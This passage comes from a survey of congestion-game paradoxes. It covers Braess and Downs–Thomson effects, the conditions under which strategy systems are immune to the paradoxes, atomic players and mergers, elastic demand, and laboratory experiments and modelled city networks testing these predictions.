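The other forbidden pattern is $U_{2,4}$, four columns in a plane, no two of them proportional. It never appears when players may take every route through a one-way network without cycles, but it can appear in other systems. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the strategies are ad, bce, bde and cde. Their costs at a demand of 1, before and after the fixed cost of e falls by 2, are as follows:

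| Resource | Cost function | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $4x+37$ | 38 | 37.5 |
| b | $24x+7$ | 19 | 20 |
| c | $24x+7$ | 19 | 20 |
| d | $24x+1$ | 19 | 20 |
| e | $4x+16$, then $4x+14$ | 19 | 17.5 |

Every strategy costs 57 before the improvement and 57.5 after it. Because e now costs less, some players switch from ad to the three strategies with three resources. Each player who switches goes from using only d to using two of b, c and d, whose costs rise steeply with use. For users of e, the cost of e falls by 1.5, but the total cost of their other two resources rises by 2.

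A strategy set can allow a paradox even when the matrix of all its strategies passes the test. Suppose that players can use abcd, aef, bef, cef or def. These five strategies can all have equal costs, and their matrix passes the test. But if b costs slightly more than a, c and d, players stop using bef, and the other four strategies can still have equal costs. Suppose also that the costs of a, c and d rise very steeply with load. When one unit of demand arrives, half a unit of existing players leaves abcd and joins the new players in dividing equally among aef, cef and def. The loads on a, c and d stay the same, but the load on b falls by half a unit. With these costs, making b slightly less costly raises every player's cost.

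### Several populations

With several populations, we choose one menu for each, and all the menus must be cheapest at the same resource prices. The test then needs another condition, which we can see by looking at what stays the same when players switch strategies.

Population 1 has strategies {ab, c}. A player who chooses ab adds 1 to the loads $x_a$ and $x_b$, and a player who chooses c adds 1 to $x_c$. Either way, the player adds 1 to both $x_a+x_c$ and $x_b+x_c$, so switching strategies does not change these totals. We call this contribution, $(1,1)$, the population's demand direction.

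We now add population 2, which can use only a, and population 3, which can use only b. The three populations then have the strategy sets of Fisk's network, where a and b are the two roads that meet at the middle town and c is the direct road. The demand directions of populations 2 and 3 are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

Chen and colleagues divide the resources into blocks, the smallest groups for which the unchanging totals can be chosen so that each involves only one group. They prove that the system is immune if and only if every block meets two conditions for every choice of menus:

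1. The demand directions of all populations that contribute to the block are parallel, meaning that they are multiples of one another.
2. The block's matroid, with the demand directions included as columns, is series-parallel.

In Fisk's network, a, b and c form a single block, which meets the second condition but not the first because $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are not parallel. If the cost of a rises so steeply that its load stays fixed, each newcomer from population 2 makes one player from population 1 switch from ab to c, so the load on b falls by one. By the response formula, slightly lowering the cost of b would therefore harm population 2.

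Parallel directions are needed because, if the sum of the populations' directions in a block has no negative basic response, any direction that is not a multiple of that sum does have one. So even if growth in all the populations together never lowers a load, growth in one of them alone may do so.

Populations can share resources without causing the paradoxes if their directions are parallel. In the three-road example, where population α can use roads 1 and 2 and population β can use roads 2 and 3, every player adds 1 to the total load on the three roads, whichever road they choose. If one population chooses one of three servers and another chooses two of the same three, their players contribute 1 and 2, which are multiples of each other, so the directions are still parallel. In every system of matroid bases, each block has only one total that stays fixed when players switch. A population's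 direction within a block is therefore a single number, so the directions are always parallel. Chen and colleagues use this argument to rederive the result that matroids are immune to the paradoxes.

Populations can also share strategies that are not matroid bases, if they share the whole choice. Suppose that one population chooses between ab and c, while another makes the same choice and also chooses between de and f. Both have the direction $(1,1)$ in the first block, and the system is immune. More generally, if immune one-population families have no resources in common, and each population chooses one strategy from each of several of them, the resulting system is immune.

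### From cost paradoxes to demand paradoxes

If no reduction in resource costs can harm anyone in a system, no reduction in demand can either. Chen and colleagues prove this as a corollary. It follows from the response formula for cross effects, which multiplies each resource's slope by its load responses to the two populations and adds up the products. When no cost reduction can harm anyone, no load response can be negative. Every term of the sum is then at least zero, so growth in one population cannot lower another's cost.

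The converse is false, because the product of two negative load responses is positive, and positive terms elsewhere can outweigh a negative term. The simplest example is Braess's network with one population, where making a link faster can raise the drivers' cost even though, in line with Hall's theorem, a fall in demand never does.

The possible paradoxes in six of the systems discussed so far are as follows.

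| Strategies of each population | Weak paradox | Strong paradox | Growth that lowers another population's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of a, b and c | No | No | No |
| {ab, c} | Yes | No | No |
| {ab, c} and {a} | Yes | Yes | No |
| {ab, c}, {a} and {b} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {ab, cd, ade} | Yes | Yes | No |
| {ab, cd, ade} and {e} | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third system, when the population confined to a grows, the load on b falls. This does not lower anyone's cost, because the only players who use b also use a, and the cost of a rises by more than the cost of b falls. If the system also had a population that used only b, that population's cost would fall.

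When costs are strictly increasing, the response formulas imply that a system is immune to the strong paradox exactly when growth can never lower the load on any resource. So if growth can lower the load on some resource, some improvement could do harm, even in a system where no population's growth can benefit another.

The corollary also simplifies the search for a paradox. If a system is not immune, it has a paradox in which every population has a demand of 1, every cost function is affine with a positive slope and a positive fixed cost, and the only change is a small reduction in one fixed cost. So if no such reduction can cause harm, neither can any combination of new capacity, lower prices and falling demand, even with curved cost functions. The test must still cover every choice of slopes and fixed costs, which is why the matrix criterion is useful.

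Chen and colleagues also show how to construct the harmful example. They find a basic response with a negative entry and make costs rise much more steeply on the resources outside that response than on those in it. They then choose fixed costs so that the strategies in the menu have equal total costs, and lower the fixed cost of the resource with the negative entry. The reduction must be small enough that the same strategies still have the lowest cost.

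### How hard it is to recognize an immune system

A proof that a system is not immune can be checked in time polynomial in the length of the list of strategies. The proof consists of one menu for each population, the name of one population, a set of resources that determines a basic response, and one resource whose entry in that response is negative. A linear program can confirm that the strategies in the menus are simultaneously minimum-cost, and solving a system of linear equations confirms the negative entry. Deciding whether a system is immune therefore belongs to coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check.

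Confirming that a system is immune may take much longer, because the direct method tests every choice of menus, and the number of choices can grow exponentially with the number of strategies. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the problem has a polynomial-time algorithm and whether it is coNP-hard, which would make such an algorithm unlikely.

The complexity result also assumes a complete list of strategies, which can be far longer than a description of the resources. A chain of 30 pairs of parallel roads has 60 roads but more than a billion routes. For road networks on which people may take any route, the recognition algorithms based on the network's shape avoid this problem. For other systems, it would help to know whether testing a small selection of menus is enough, or whether one can build every immune system from simple pieces, as one can build every series-parallel network from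 single edges, but both questions remain open.

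## Interacting costs, economies of scale, large players and elastic demand

The conditions that exclude the paradoxes apply to a model in which each resource's cost depends only on its own load and never falls as that load rises, every player is negligibly small, and everyone plays whatever the cost. Real traffic violates all of these assumptions. Hall's theorem, which states that a population's growth never lowers its own cost, depends on some of them more than on others.

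### When traffic on one road delays another

Where a side road meets a main road, cars on the main road delay those waiting to join it, while the waiting cars delay the main road hardly at all. To allow for such effects, let the cost $c_r(x)$ of resource $r$ depend on the whole list of loads $x$. Dafermos and Nagurney studied this case on the assumption that costs are strongly monotone. This means that there is a positive number $\alpha$ such that any two lists of loads $x$ and $y$ satisfy

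$$\sum_r\bigl(c_r(y)-c_r(x)\bigr)(y_r-x_r)\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_r(y_r-x_r)^2 .$$

Roughly speaking, a road's own traffic must affect its cost more than traffic elsewhere does.

Under this condition, the own effect stays positive. The frozen-cost argument compares players' combined bills at fixed prices, so it works however the prices arise, and it again gives

$$\sum_h\bigl(\lambda^h(\nu)-\lambda^h(\mu)\bigr)(\nu^h-\mu^h)\;\ge\;\sum_r\bigl(c_r(y)-c_r(x)\bigr)(y_r-x_r).$$

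Strong monotonicity makes the right-hand side nonnegative. If only one population grows, its cost therefore cannot fall, and Dafermos and Nagurney prove that it always rises. They also derive formulas for the effect on every other population, whose cost may fall. For affine costs $c_r(x)=\sum_s a_{rs}x_s+b_r$, the earlier response formula becomes

$$\frac{\partial\lambda^g}{\partial\mu^h}=\sum_{r,s}a_{rs}\,u^g_r\,u^h_s ,$$

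where $u^g_r$ is again the change in the load on $r$ per unit of growth in $g$.

The cross effects need no longer be symmetric. Suppose the cost of the main road equals its load, and the cost of the side road equals its own load plus half the load on the main road. An extra driver on the main road then adds 1/2 to the cost of the side road, but an extra driver on the side road does not change the cost of the main road.

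When the cost of one resource depends on the load on another, newcomers can also help another population in resource selection games, where each player uses a single resource, even if the costs are strongly monotone. Suppose that two units of drivers can take either an avenue or a bypass, one unit must take a lane that crosses the avenue, and a side street also crosses the avenue. The bypass and the street each cost their own load. The lane costs its own load plus the load on the avenue, and the avenue costs its own load plus the load on the street. When the street is empty, the avenue and the bypass carry one unit each, and the lane costs 2. If one unit of new traffic arrives on the street, half a unit moves from the avenue to the bypass, and the cost of the lane falls to 1.5.

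Without monotonicity, even the own effect can be negative. Suppose a single population chooses between road 1, which costs $10x_1+4x_2$, and road 2, which costs $6x_1+x_2+12$. Extra traffic on either road raises the cost of both, and each level of demand has exactly one equilibrium.

| Demand | Load on road 1 | Load on road 2 | Cost to each driver | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
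| 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 23 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

A newcomer on road 2 adds 4 to the cost of road 1 and only 1 to the cost of road 2, so drivers leave road 1. Each driver raises costs far more on road 1 than on road 2, so their move lowers the cost of both roads. When demand rises from 3 to 4, both costs fall by 14 while the loads change by −3 and +4. The sum in the monotonicity condition is therefore $(-14)(-3)+(-14)(4)=-14$, which violates the condition.

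Dafermos and Nagurney show that a new route lowers the cost to the population it serves if a certain test matrix is positive semidefinite, which rules out Braess's paradox for that population.

### Vehicles that take up different amounts of road

A lorry takes up more of a road than a car, and a self-driving car that follows others closely takes up less. Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, studied what happens when autonomous cars replace some of the ordinary ones. If a road has capacity $m$ for ordinary cars and $M$ for autonomous ones, its cost in their model depends on

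$$\frac{\text{ordinary cars}}{m}+\frac{\text{autonomous cars}}{M}.$$

An autonomous car therefore counts as a fraction $m/M$ of an ordinary one.

If this fraction is the same on every road, replacing cars with autonomous ones affects costs like removing some of the cars. With a single population, Hall's theorem then implies that nobody's cost rises. With several populations, replacing cars can do harm, just as cutting demand can. Mehr and Horowitz show this on Fisk's network, with 17 travellers from a to b, 20 from a to c and 90 from b to c. If all the a-to-b cars become autonomous and take up a quarter of the space, they count as only 4.25 cars. With the road costs used before, the a-to-b cost falls from 18 to 9.5. But more a-to-c travellers now go through b, so the b-to-c cost rises from 91 to 95.25, and the total cost rises from 10,676 to 10,829. Mehr and Horowitz note that something similar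 could happen if a rich neighbourhood adopted autonomous cars first. They also prove that, with affine costs and the same fraction on every road, the total can never rise by more than a third.

If the fraction varies between roads, even a single population can lose. Suppose autonomous cars save space only on the link in Braess's original network, so that the link's cost is $10+2x$ when all cars are ordinary and $10+x$ when all are autonomous. With six units of traffic, replacing every car raises each driver's cost from 90.8 to 92. The new cars in effect widen the link, which draws more drivers onto the two congested roads.

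Mixed traffic can also make the number of cars on each route differ between equilibria. For example, if equal numbers of ordinary and autonomous cars use two identical routes, one route may carry mostly ordinary cars and the other mostly autonomous ones. The costs are still unique if the fraction is the same everywhere. Mehr and Horowitz find that if it varies, the same demands can have equilibria with different total costs.

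Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz found the same problem in resource selection games where a player's weight depends on the resource as well as on the player. A lorry, for instance, may cause much more congestion than a car on a narrow road but only slightly more on a wide one. One of their examples can be described as computing jobs on two servers, each with a cost equal to its load. One unit of image-processing jobs has weight 1 on server 1 and weight 2 on server 2, and one unit of text-analysis jobs has the opposite weights. If each type uses the server where its weight is 1, both servers have cost 1. If each type uses the other server, both have cost 2. Both arrangements are equilibria, because a single user who switches servers faces the same cost. There are also equilibria at every cost between 1 and 2.

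Demand then no longer determines the equilibrium cost. Both types could grow by half while the cost fell from 2 to 1.5, only because users had moved from the worst equilibrium to the best. Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz restore uniqueness by considering only strong equilibria, in which no group of players can all gain by switching together. In the example, only the equilibrium with a cost of 1 is strong.

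Players may also differ in how much congestion bothers them rather than in how much they cause. Milchtaich (2003) found in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks* that the shape of the network then determines whether their equilibrium costs are always unique.

### Services that improve with use

A busy train line can run more trains, which shortens the wait for everyone. When a cost falls with use, new users can lower it without displacing anybody. The best-known consequence is the Downs–Thomson paradox, named after Anthony Downs and J. Michael Thomson, in which a better road makes journeys slower for both drivers and train passengers.

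Suppose 30,000 commuters choose between driving and taking the train. With $x$ thousand drivers, a car journey takes $10+2x$ minutes. With $t$ thousand passengers, a train journey takes $50-t$ minutes, including the wait. At equilibrium, 10,000 people drive, 20,000 take the train, and every journey takes 30 minutes. The following table shows the effects of four separate changes.

| Change | Drivers (thousands) | Train passengers (thousands) | Minutes for everyone |
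|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Wider road, taking $10+1.5x$ minutes | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Trains 3 minutes faster | 7 | 23 | 24 |
| 5,000 more commuters | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| 2,000 more people who can only drive | 8 | 24 | 26 |

Widening the road draws passengers off the trains, which then run less often, so still more passengers switch to driving. The trip keeps getting longer until the cost of driving falls to $10+\tfrac43x$, when everybody drives and the trip takes 50 minutes. Further widening shortens the trip, because the trains have no passengers left to lose, but it is back to 30 minutes only when the road has three times its original capacity.

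Growth in demand has the opposite effect. Five thousand more commuters cut everyone's journey by ten minutes, and the total time spent travelling falls from 900,000 to 700,000 minutes. Hall's theorem fails here because one of the slopes is negative. Each additional thousand commuters reduces the number of drivers by one thousand and adds two thousand train passengers. By the response formula, the own effect is

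$$2\cdot(-1)^2+(-1)\cdot 2^2=-2 .$$

Even people who cannot use the train benefit when more people like them arrive, as the last row of the table shows. The newcomers take up road space, but they cause twice as many other drivers to switch to the train. In Fisk's two-mode models, extra car traffic could likewise lower the cost of public transport journeys.

The train example has only one equilibrium because the road becomes congested faster than the trains improve. In other games, economies of scale can produce several equilibria. Feldman and Tamir (2012), in *Conflicting Congestion Effects*, distinguish models in which costs rise with load from models in which the users of a resource share a fixed cost. Suppose that 30 passengers can share a minibus that costs 60 to hire or another that costs 90. Each pays 2 if they all take the cheaper bus and 3 if they all take the more expensive one.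 Both outcomes are equilibria, because a passenger who switched would have to pay for the other bus alone. With ten more passengers, the fares would fall to 1.50 and 2.25, so 40 passengers on the more expensive bus would still each pay more than 30 on the cheaper one.

### When players are large

A freight company with many lorries knows that sending another one down a road will delay its own lorries already there. Games with such players are called atomic. *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks* (Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, 2010) distinguishes unsplittable games, in which each player sends all of its traffic by one route, from splittable games, in which a player can divide its traffic among several routes.

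Members of the same population can have different costs in an unsplittable game. If three drivers share two roads, each with a cost equal to the number of drivers on it, then at equilibrium two drivers use one road at a cost of 2 and the third uses the other at a cost of 1. Neither of the two gains by switching, because the other road would then also cost 2. Adding players can still lower the total cost. If every traveller in Fisk's network is a player of size 1, the equilibria for the earlier demands are unchanged, so three more a-to-b travellers still displace one a-to-c traveller and cut the total cost from 12,444 to 12,384.

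In a splittable game, each player minimizes its own combined cost. If player $k$ has a load of $x^k_r$ on resource $r$, its marginal cost there is

$$c_r(x_r)+x^k_r\,c_r'(x_r).$$

A large player's marginal cost on a resource is the delay that an extra unit of its traffic incurs plus the delay that this unit causes to the rest of the player's traffic. At equilibrium, this marginal cost is the same on every resource the player uses and no lower on any other it could use. A negligible player counts only the first delay. A player who controls all the traffic counts every delay and so minimizes the total cost.

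Replacing small players with larger ones helps on parallel roads that are open to everyone. For such networks, Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, proved that if costs are convex and strictly increasing, everybody's average cost falls when some negligible players form coalitions. The players who stay outside the coalitions gain the most.

For the same reason, firms may lose by merging. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (Wan, 2015) gives an example in which a firm gains by splitting in two, and we can reverse it to get a merger. One unit of traffic can take road 1, which costs $10+x$, or road 2, which costs $1+10x$. Firm A controls half the traffic, and firms B and C control a quarter each.

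| Who controls the traffic | Load on road 1 | Cost of A's half | Cost of the other half | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible players | 0.09 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 10.09 |
| A, B and C | 0.30 | 4.59 | 4.125 | 8.71 |
| A, and B merged with C | 0.36 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 8.45 |
| One firm | 0.50 | 4.125 | 4.125 | 8.25 |

Road 2 has a low cost that is sensitive to traffic, so a large firm sends some of its traffic by road 1 to reduce congestion for the rest of its traffic on road 2. Before the merger, A sends half of its traffic by road 1, while B and C leave almost all of theirs on road 2 and benefit from the traffic A keeps off it. After B and C merge, they send 36% of their traffic by road 1, and A cuts its own share to 36%. The merger lowers the total cost, but A's cost falls by more than the total does, so the combined cost of B and C rises.

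Bhaskar and colleagues prove that, on any series-parallel network with one origin and one destination, large players with convex costs never produce a higher total cost than negligible ones. They call the ratio between the two totals the price of collusion, a term they credit to Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler.

With several populations, a merger can raise the total cost. Catoni and Pallottino (1991), in *Traffic Equilibrium Paradoxes*, gave the first numerical examples in which fewer independent players did not mean a lower total. We can see why on Fisk's network. Suppose that a haulage firm takes over all 20 a-to-c trips, while the 1 a-to-b traveller and the 100 b-to-c travellers remain independent. If the firm sends $y$ of its lorries through b, its cost is

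$$y\,(101+2y)+(20-y)(110-y),$$

which is smallest at $y=29/6$, or about 4.83. As independent drivers, only 3 of the 20 went through b.

| Population | Cost to each with independent drivers | Cost to each after the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| a to b | 4 | 5.83 |
| a to c | 107 | 106.50 (average) |
| b to c | 103 | 104.83 |
| All (total cost) | 12,444 | 12,619 |

Most of the firm's lorries are on the direct road, where they delay one another. By sending more lorries through b, the firm shifts some of the delay to the b-to-c travellers, whose costs it ignores. The firm saves about 10 in all, while the other travellers lose about 185.

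Adding a-to-b travellers still lowers the total cost after the takeover, but by less. If their number rises from 1 to 4, the firm sends half a lorry fewer through b, whereas independent drivers would have sent one fewer. The b-to-c cost falls from 104.83 to 104.33, and the total falls by about 9, compared with 60 before the takeover.

Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, extended Catoni and Pallottino's examples to mergers that raise the merging firms' own costs. They also found that the paradox cannot occur if all firms are the same size and share an origin and a destination. In that case, the equilibrium minimizes a potential function, and the total cost never exceeds the total cost with negligible players in any network. Dividing a fixed total demand among a larger number of equal firms makes the outcome less efficient.

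Comparisons like these are harder on general networks because a splittable game can have more than one equilibrium, as Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues showed in *On the uniqueness of equilibrium in atomic splittable routing games*. The equilibrium is unique when every strategy is a single resource and costs are affine. In *Equilibrium computation in resource allocation games*, Harks and Timmermans (2021) give an efficient algorithm for finding it. They also show how to translate a model of firms competing over how much to sell in each of several markets into a game of this kind.

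### When travellers can stay at home

So far, everyone has travelled whatever the cost. With elastic demand, fewer people travel when the cost is higher. Let $C(q)$ be the highest cost at which $q$ people are willing to travel, which falls as $q$ rises. If $\lambda(q)$ is the equilibrium cost on the network when $q$ people travel, the number who actually travel satisfies

$$\lambda(q)=C(q).$$

If $q$ were larger, some travellers would find the trip not worth its cost, and if it were smaller, some people at home would want to travel.

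Levinson applied this condition to Braess's original network, with $C(q)=180-30q$. Without the link, the cost is $50+5.5q$, so 3.66 units of traffic travel at a cost of 70.14. With the link, everyone uses the link at this level of demand and the cost is $10+21q$, so traffic falls to 3.33 units and the cost rises to 80.00.

This is the reverse of induced demand, the extra traffic that appears when a new road lowers the cost of travel. The same link on the same network can have either effect, depending on how many people want to travel. The table compares Levinson's demand curve with a lower one.

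| | $C(q)=100-30q$ | $C(q)=180-30q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic before and after the link opens | 1.41 → 1.76 | 3.66 → 3.33 |
| Cost before and after | 57.7 → 47.1 | 70.1 → 80.0 |
| Cost after, if traffic had not changed | 39.6 | 86.4 |

In the first case, newcomers use up about two-fifths of the time that the link would have saved each traveller. In the second case, people who stop travelling reduce the harm to those who still travel. Elastic demand reduces both the benefit and the harm of a new road without reversing either. At a traffic level of about 2.58, the cost is about 64.2 with or without the link. If more than 2.58 units of traffic would travel at that cost, the link does harm, unless demand is so high that nobody uses the link.

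Levinson tried 143 combinations of height and slope for the demand curve. Adding the link raised the cost and reduced traffic in 97 of them, and lowered the cost and increased traffic in the other 46. This split doesn't generalize, because it depends on the range of curves he chose. Traffic moved in the opposite direction to cost because the demand curve slopes downward.

When demand is elastic, total travel cost is a poor measure of welfare, because it falls whenever people give up trips they would have liked to make. A better measure is travellers' total surplus, which is what their trips are worth to them minus what the trips cost. In Levinson's example, the link reduces this surplus from about 201 to 167.

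We can turn elastic demand into fixed demand by treating staying at home as another resource. In Levinson's example, at most 6 units of traffic would travel even if the journey were free. When $x$ of them stay at home, $6-x$ travel, and the next trip given up is worth $C(6-x)=30x$. The traffic is therefore the same as in Braess's network with a fixed demand of 6 and an extra road from origin to destination that costs $30x$ when $x$ units use it. With the link open, 2.67 units take this extra road, at a cost of 80 each.

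Many earlier results therefore carry over to elastic demand. Adding potential travellers shifts the demand curve to the right, and by Hall's theorem this never lowers their population's cost of travel. Braess's paradox still cannot occur with a single population on a series-parallel network, because adding the imaginary road in parallel keeps the network series-parallel. In a resource selection game, each population gains one more resource of its own. The result is still a resource selection game, so growth in one population still never helps another.

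The same is not true of populations that use several resources together. Take Fisk's network without the direct road, so that everyone going from a to c must pass through b. With fixed demand, no population's growth can help another, because nobody has a choice of route. Now suppose 20 people might travel from a to c, and $q$ of them do so if the cost is $110-q$. When $x$ of them stay at home, the next trip is worth $90+x$, which is what the direct road cost when $x$ people used it. With 1 traveller from a to b and 100 from b to c, three people travel from a to c. If three more a-to-b travellers arrive, one of the a-to-c travellers stays at home and the b-to-c cost falls from 103 to 102, as it did when that traveller could switch to the direct road.

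## What experiments and traffic data show

In a laboratory, researchers can set the number of travellers and the cost formula for every road, then see which routes people choose. Because the formulas are taken from the theory, the experiments can show whether people reach an equilibrium, but not whether real roads behave as the formulas assume. Observations of real traffic could test both, but many other things may change at the same time as the roads or the demand.

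### Groups of 10, 20 and 40

Rapoport, Mak and Zwick (2006), in *Navigating congested networks with variable demand*, kept the roads of Braess's four-node network fixed and varied the number of players. Rapoport, Gisches and Mak (2022), in *Strategic Decisions in Directed Networks*, summarize the predictions and results. At equilibrium, everyone in groups of up to 20 takes the middle link. This does no harm in groups of up to 14 but makes everyone worse off in groups of 15 to 20. Above 20, the share of players using the link falls as the group grows, and nobody uses it in groups of 42 or more. The limits of 14, 20 and 42 are in nearly the same ratio as the demands of 2/3, 1 and 2 in the earlier four-node example.

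The researchers tested three group sizes.

| Players in a group | Equilibrium | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Everyone takes the link, which does no harm | All 24 groups quickly reached equilibrium |
| 20 | Everyone takes the link, which harms everyone | All 12 groups reached equilibrium, but more slowly |
| 40 | Almost nobody takes the link | About 90% of players avoided the link |

The groups of 20 could have doubled their earnings by ignoring the link and splitting equally between the other two routes. Nearly all 20 people in these groups used the link, but only about four did in the groups of 40. The load on a road can therefore fall as demand grows when real people choose the routes, as it does in calculations.

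All the players had the same origin and destination, however, so the experiment could not show whether one population's growth lowers another's cost.

### Braess's paradox in the laboratory

In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (2009), Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues compared the same people's choices with and without the link. Six groups of 18 students played 40 rounds on each network. Each congestible road cost 10 times the number of players on it, the other two roads cost 210 each, and the link was free. The equilibrium cost was 300 without the link and 360 with it.

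Three groups started without the link and three started with it, in case people reacted differently to losing an option than to gaining one. The order made no difference. On both networks, the players' choices approached equilibrium, though most groups needed all 40 rounds.

A second experiment used a larger network, in which two new links increased the number of routes from three to five. At equilibrium, all 18 players should have taken the two new routes, nine on each. After 80 rounds, only about two-thirds of them did. Rapoport and colleagues suggest that 80 rounds were too few, or that the players still on the original routes may have realized that the whole group would be better off using those routes.

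Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, tested a network with four routes and two free links that created two more. Ten groups of 18 played 60 rounds with the links, then 60 without. After each round, players in five groups learned how many people had taken each route and what it had cost them. Players in the other five groups learned this only for their own route. The average travel costs over the last ten rounds, calculated from the reported payoffs, were as follows.

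| | Equilibrium cost | Players informed about all routes | Players informed about their own route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the links | 190 | 199.4 | 194.8 |
| With the links | 240 | 235.6 | 234.6 |
| Increase due to the links | 26% | 18% | 20% |

The links raised costs by less than the theory predicts, for two reasons. Without the links, the equilibrium split of players also minimizes the average cost, so any fluctuation around it raises that average. With the links, two or three of the 18 players were still using the original routes at the end, which kept the average cost below its equilibrium level.

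Experience made the outcome worse, even though the same people faced the same choice 60 times and could have learned to cooperate by avoiding the links. Among the players informed about all routes, the number on the original routes fell from about 8.6 in the first round to 2.4 in the last. These players also earned less than those with less information, who were slower to abandon the original routes.

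Earnings in these experiments exaggerate the paradox. Each player received 290 units per round and paid the travel cost out of them, so equilibrium earnings were 100 without the links and 50 with them. Gisches and Rapoport chose the reward so that a 26% rise in cost would halve earnings, whereas a driver on a real road would experience only the rise in cost.

Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009), in *Network architecture and traffic flows*, also found that a Braess-type improvement lowered payoffs as players adjusted their routes. When they instead improved one of two parallel roads, the new traffic on that road cancelled only some of the initial gain. In both cases, total flows were close to equilibrium, with some systematic deviations that a simple model of learning from past payoffs could reproduce.

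### Steady averages and restless individuals

Traffic can keep fluctuating even when its average is close to equilibrium. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2006) had 12 groups of 18 people choose between two roads for 200 rounds. A journey took $6+2n$ minutes on the main road and $12+3n$ minutes on the side road when $n$ people used it. At equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 take the side road, and every journey takes 30 minutes.

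The average number on the side road was 5.98 when players learned only their own travel time, and 6.06 when they learned the travel times on both roads. Both averages were almost exactly at equilibrium. But between four and five of the 18 players changed roads each round, and the number on the side road had a standard deviation of about 1.7. These fluctuations continued until the end of the experiment.

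They also made journeys longer. If $s$ people take the side road, the group's combined travel time is

$$(18-s)(42-2s)+s(12+3s)=756-66s+5s^2 .$$

At $s=6$ this is 540 minutes. A standard deviation of 1.7 around 6 adds an average of $5\times1.7^2$, or about 14 minutes, which is nearly 3%. Measured costs can therefore exceed the equilibrium cost even when the average loads exactly equal the equilibrium loads.

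Random choice does not explain the fluctuations well. In one equilibrium, every player independently picks the main road with a probability of 0.68, but this would produce 72% more road changes than the experiment did. Selten and colleagues found that 44% of the players tended to switch after a bad result, while 14% tended to switch after a good one, perhaps because they expected others to crowd onto a road that had just been quick. People who switched more often generally earned less.

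The fluctuations also appear on other networks. In *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (2023), 312 people in 17 groups chose among two or three routes for 75 to 110 rounds, and the flows never settled. The equilibrium describes the group well but predicts little about what any one member will do. In one of Gisches and Rapoport's groups, one player kept to the same route throughout each half of the experiment, while four others switched almost every round.

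### Fleets, public transport and shared rides

Other experiments relaxed the model's assumptions about players and costs. Rapoport and colleagues summarize a 2014 experiment that compared four players, who controlled fleets of 8, 5, 3 and 2 trucks, with 18 players who each controlled one truck. New links raised travel costs in both cases, so the paradox persisted, but costs were lower with the fleets because each owner could coordinate several trucks.

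The Downs–Thomson paradox, in which a better road makes everyone's journey worse, also has some laboratory support. In a 2012 working paper, *Downs-Thomson paradox and public transit capacity choice in the laboratory*, participants chose between driving and public transport, and an operator chose the public transport capacity. Increasing road capacity moved people from public transport to the road and lowered the whole group's payoffs. Operators provided more capacity than the model predicted. The model also predicted that reducing road capacity would raise payoffs, but payoffs did not rise. So even if widening a road did harm, narrowing it again may not help.

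When a shared service gets cheaper with use, adding players lowers its cost only if they use it, and people may not reach the best equilibrium. In another experiment that Rapoport and colleagues describe, ten players could travel privately for 20, share a carpool for $10+70/m$ each, or share a shuttle for $150/m$ each, where $m$ is the number who share. If all ten make the same choice, each pays 20, 17 or 15 respectively. All three outcomes are equilibria, since nobody gains by switching alone. After 50 rounds, only five of the ten groups had settled on the shuttle. When each player's cost of travelling privately varied at random and only that player knew it, nine of ten groups ended up travelling privately, the worst of the equilibria.

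### Calculations on city networks

Most of the evidence from real cities consists of computed predictions. Researchers take a map of the roads, estimate how each road's travel time depends on traffic and how many people make each trip, and calculate the equilibrium before and after a change. The map and some of the estimates may come from real data.

The best-known calculation for changes in demand uses a model of Winnipeg's road network. Fisk and Pallottino published it in 1981 as *Empirical Evidence for Equilibrium Paradoxes with Implications for Optimal Planning Strategies*. Cominetti and colleagues cite it to show that growth in demand could lower costs in a real city, while Gisches and Rapoport cite it as support for Braess's paradox. Despite its title, the paper's examples are not measurements of journeys that became quicker as traffic grew. They do make it more plausible that a real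 network could have a negative cross effect, since nobody designed Winnipeg's streets to produce one.

Youn, Gastner and Jeong (2008), in *Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, made similar calculations for Boston, New York and London. Their Boston network had 246 one-way links. In each city, they found streets whose closure would reduce predicted travel times. They concluded that the paradox is "more than academic curiosity", which is fair if it means the paradox can occur on realistic street maps. To confirm the prediction, a city would have to close one of the streets and measure travel times.

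Which streets to close also depends on the amount of traffic. *Efficient networks take work* (McCahill, 2018) describes researchers who removed one or two links at a time from a modelled network and recalculated total travel time at several levels of demand, to see when particular links became a problem. McCahill suggests that temporary closures might sometimes help, but thinks road agencies would more likely use turning restrictions, signals at motorway entrances or variable tolls.

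Even when demand is fixed, testing one link at a time can mislead. In *Paradox Links Can Improve System Efficiency*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2019) give an example with two populations in which adding either of two links raises the total cost but adding both lowers it. They also report this kind of reversal in a model of part of the road network in Harbin, China. If a city already has one harmful link, adding another may therefore work better than closing the first.

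### Three famous road closures

Unlike calculations, a road closure can give direct evidence of Braess's paradox, but only if we know that the same trips became quicker, that this was not because fewer people were travelling, and that nothing else had changed. None of the three best-known cases meets these conditions, and Gisches and Rapoport call the field evidence mostly anecdotal.

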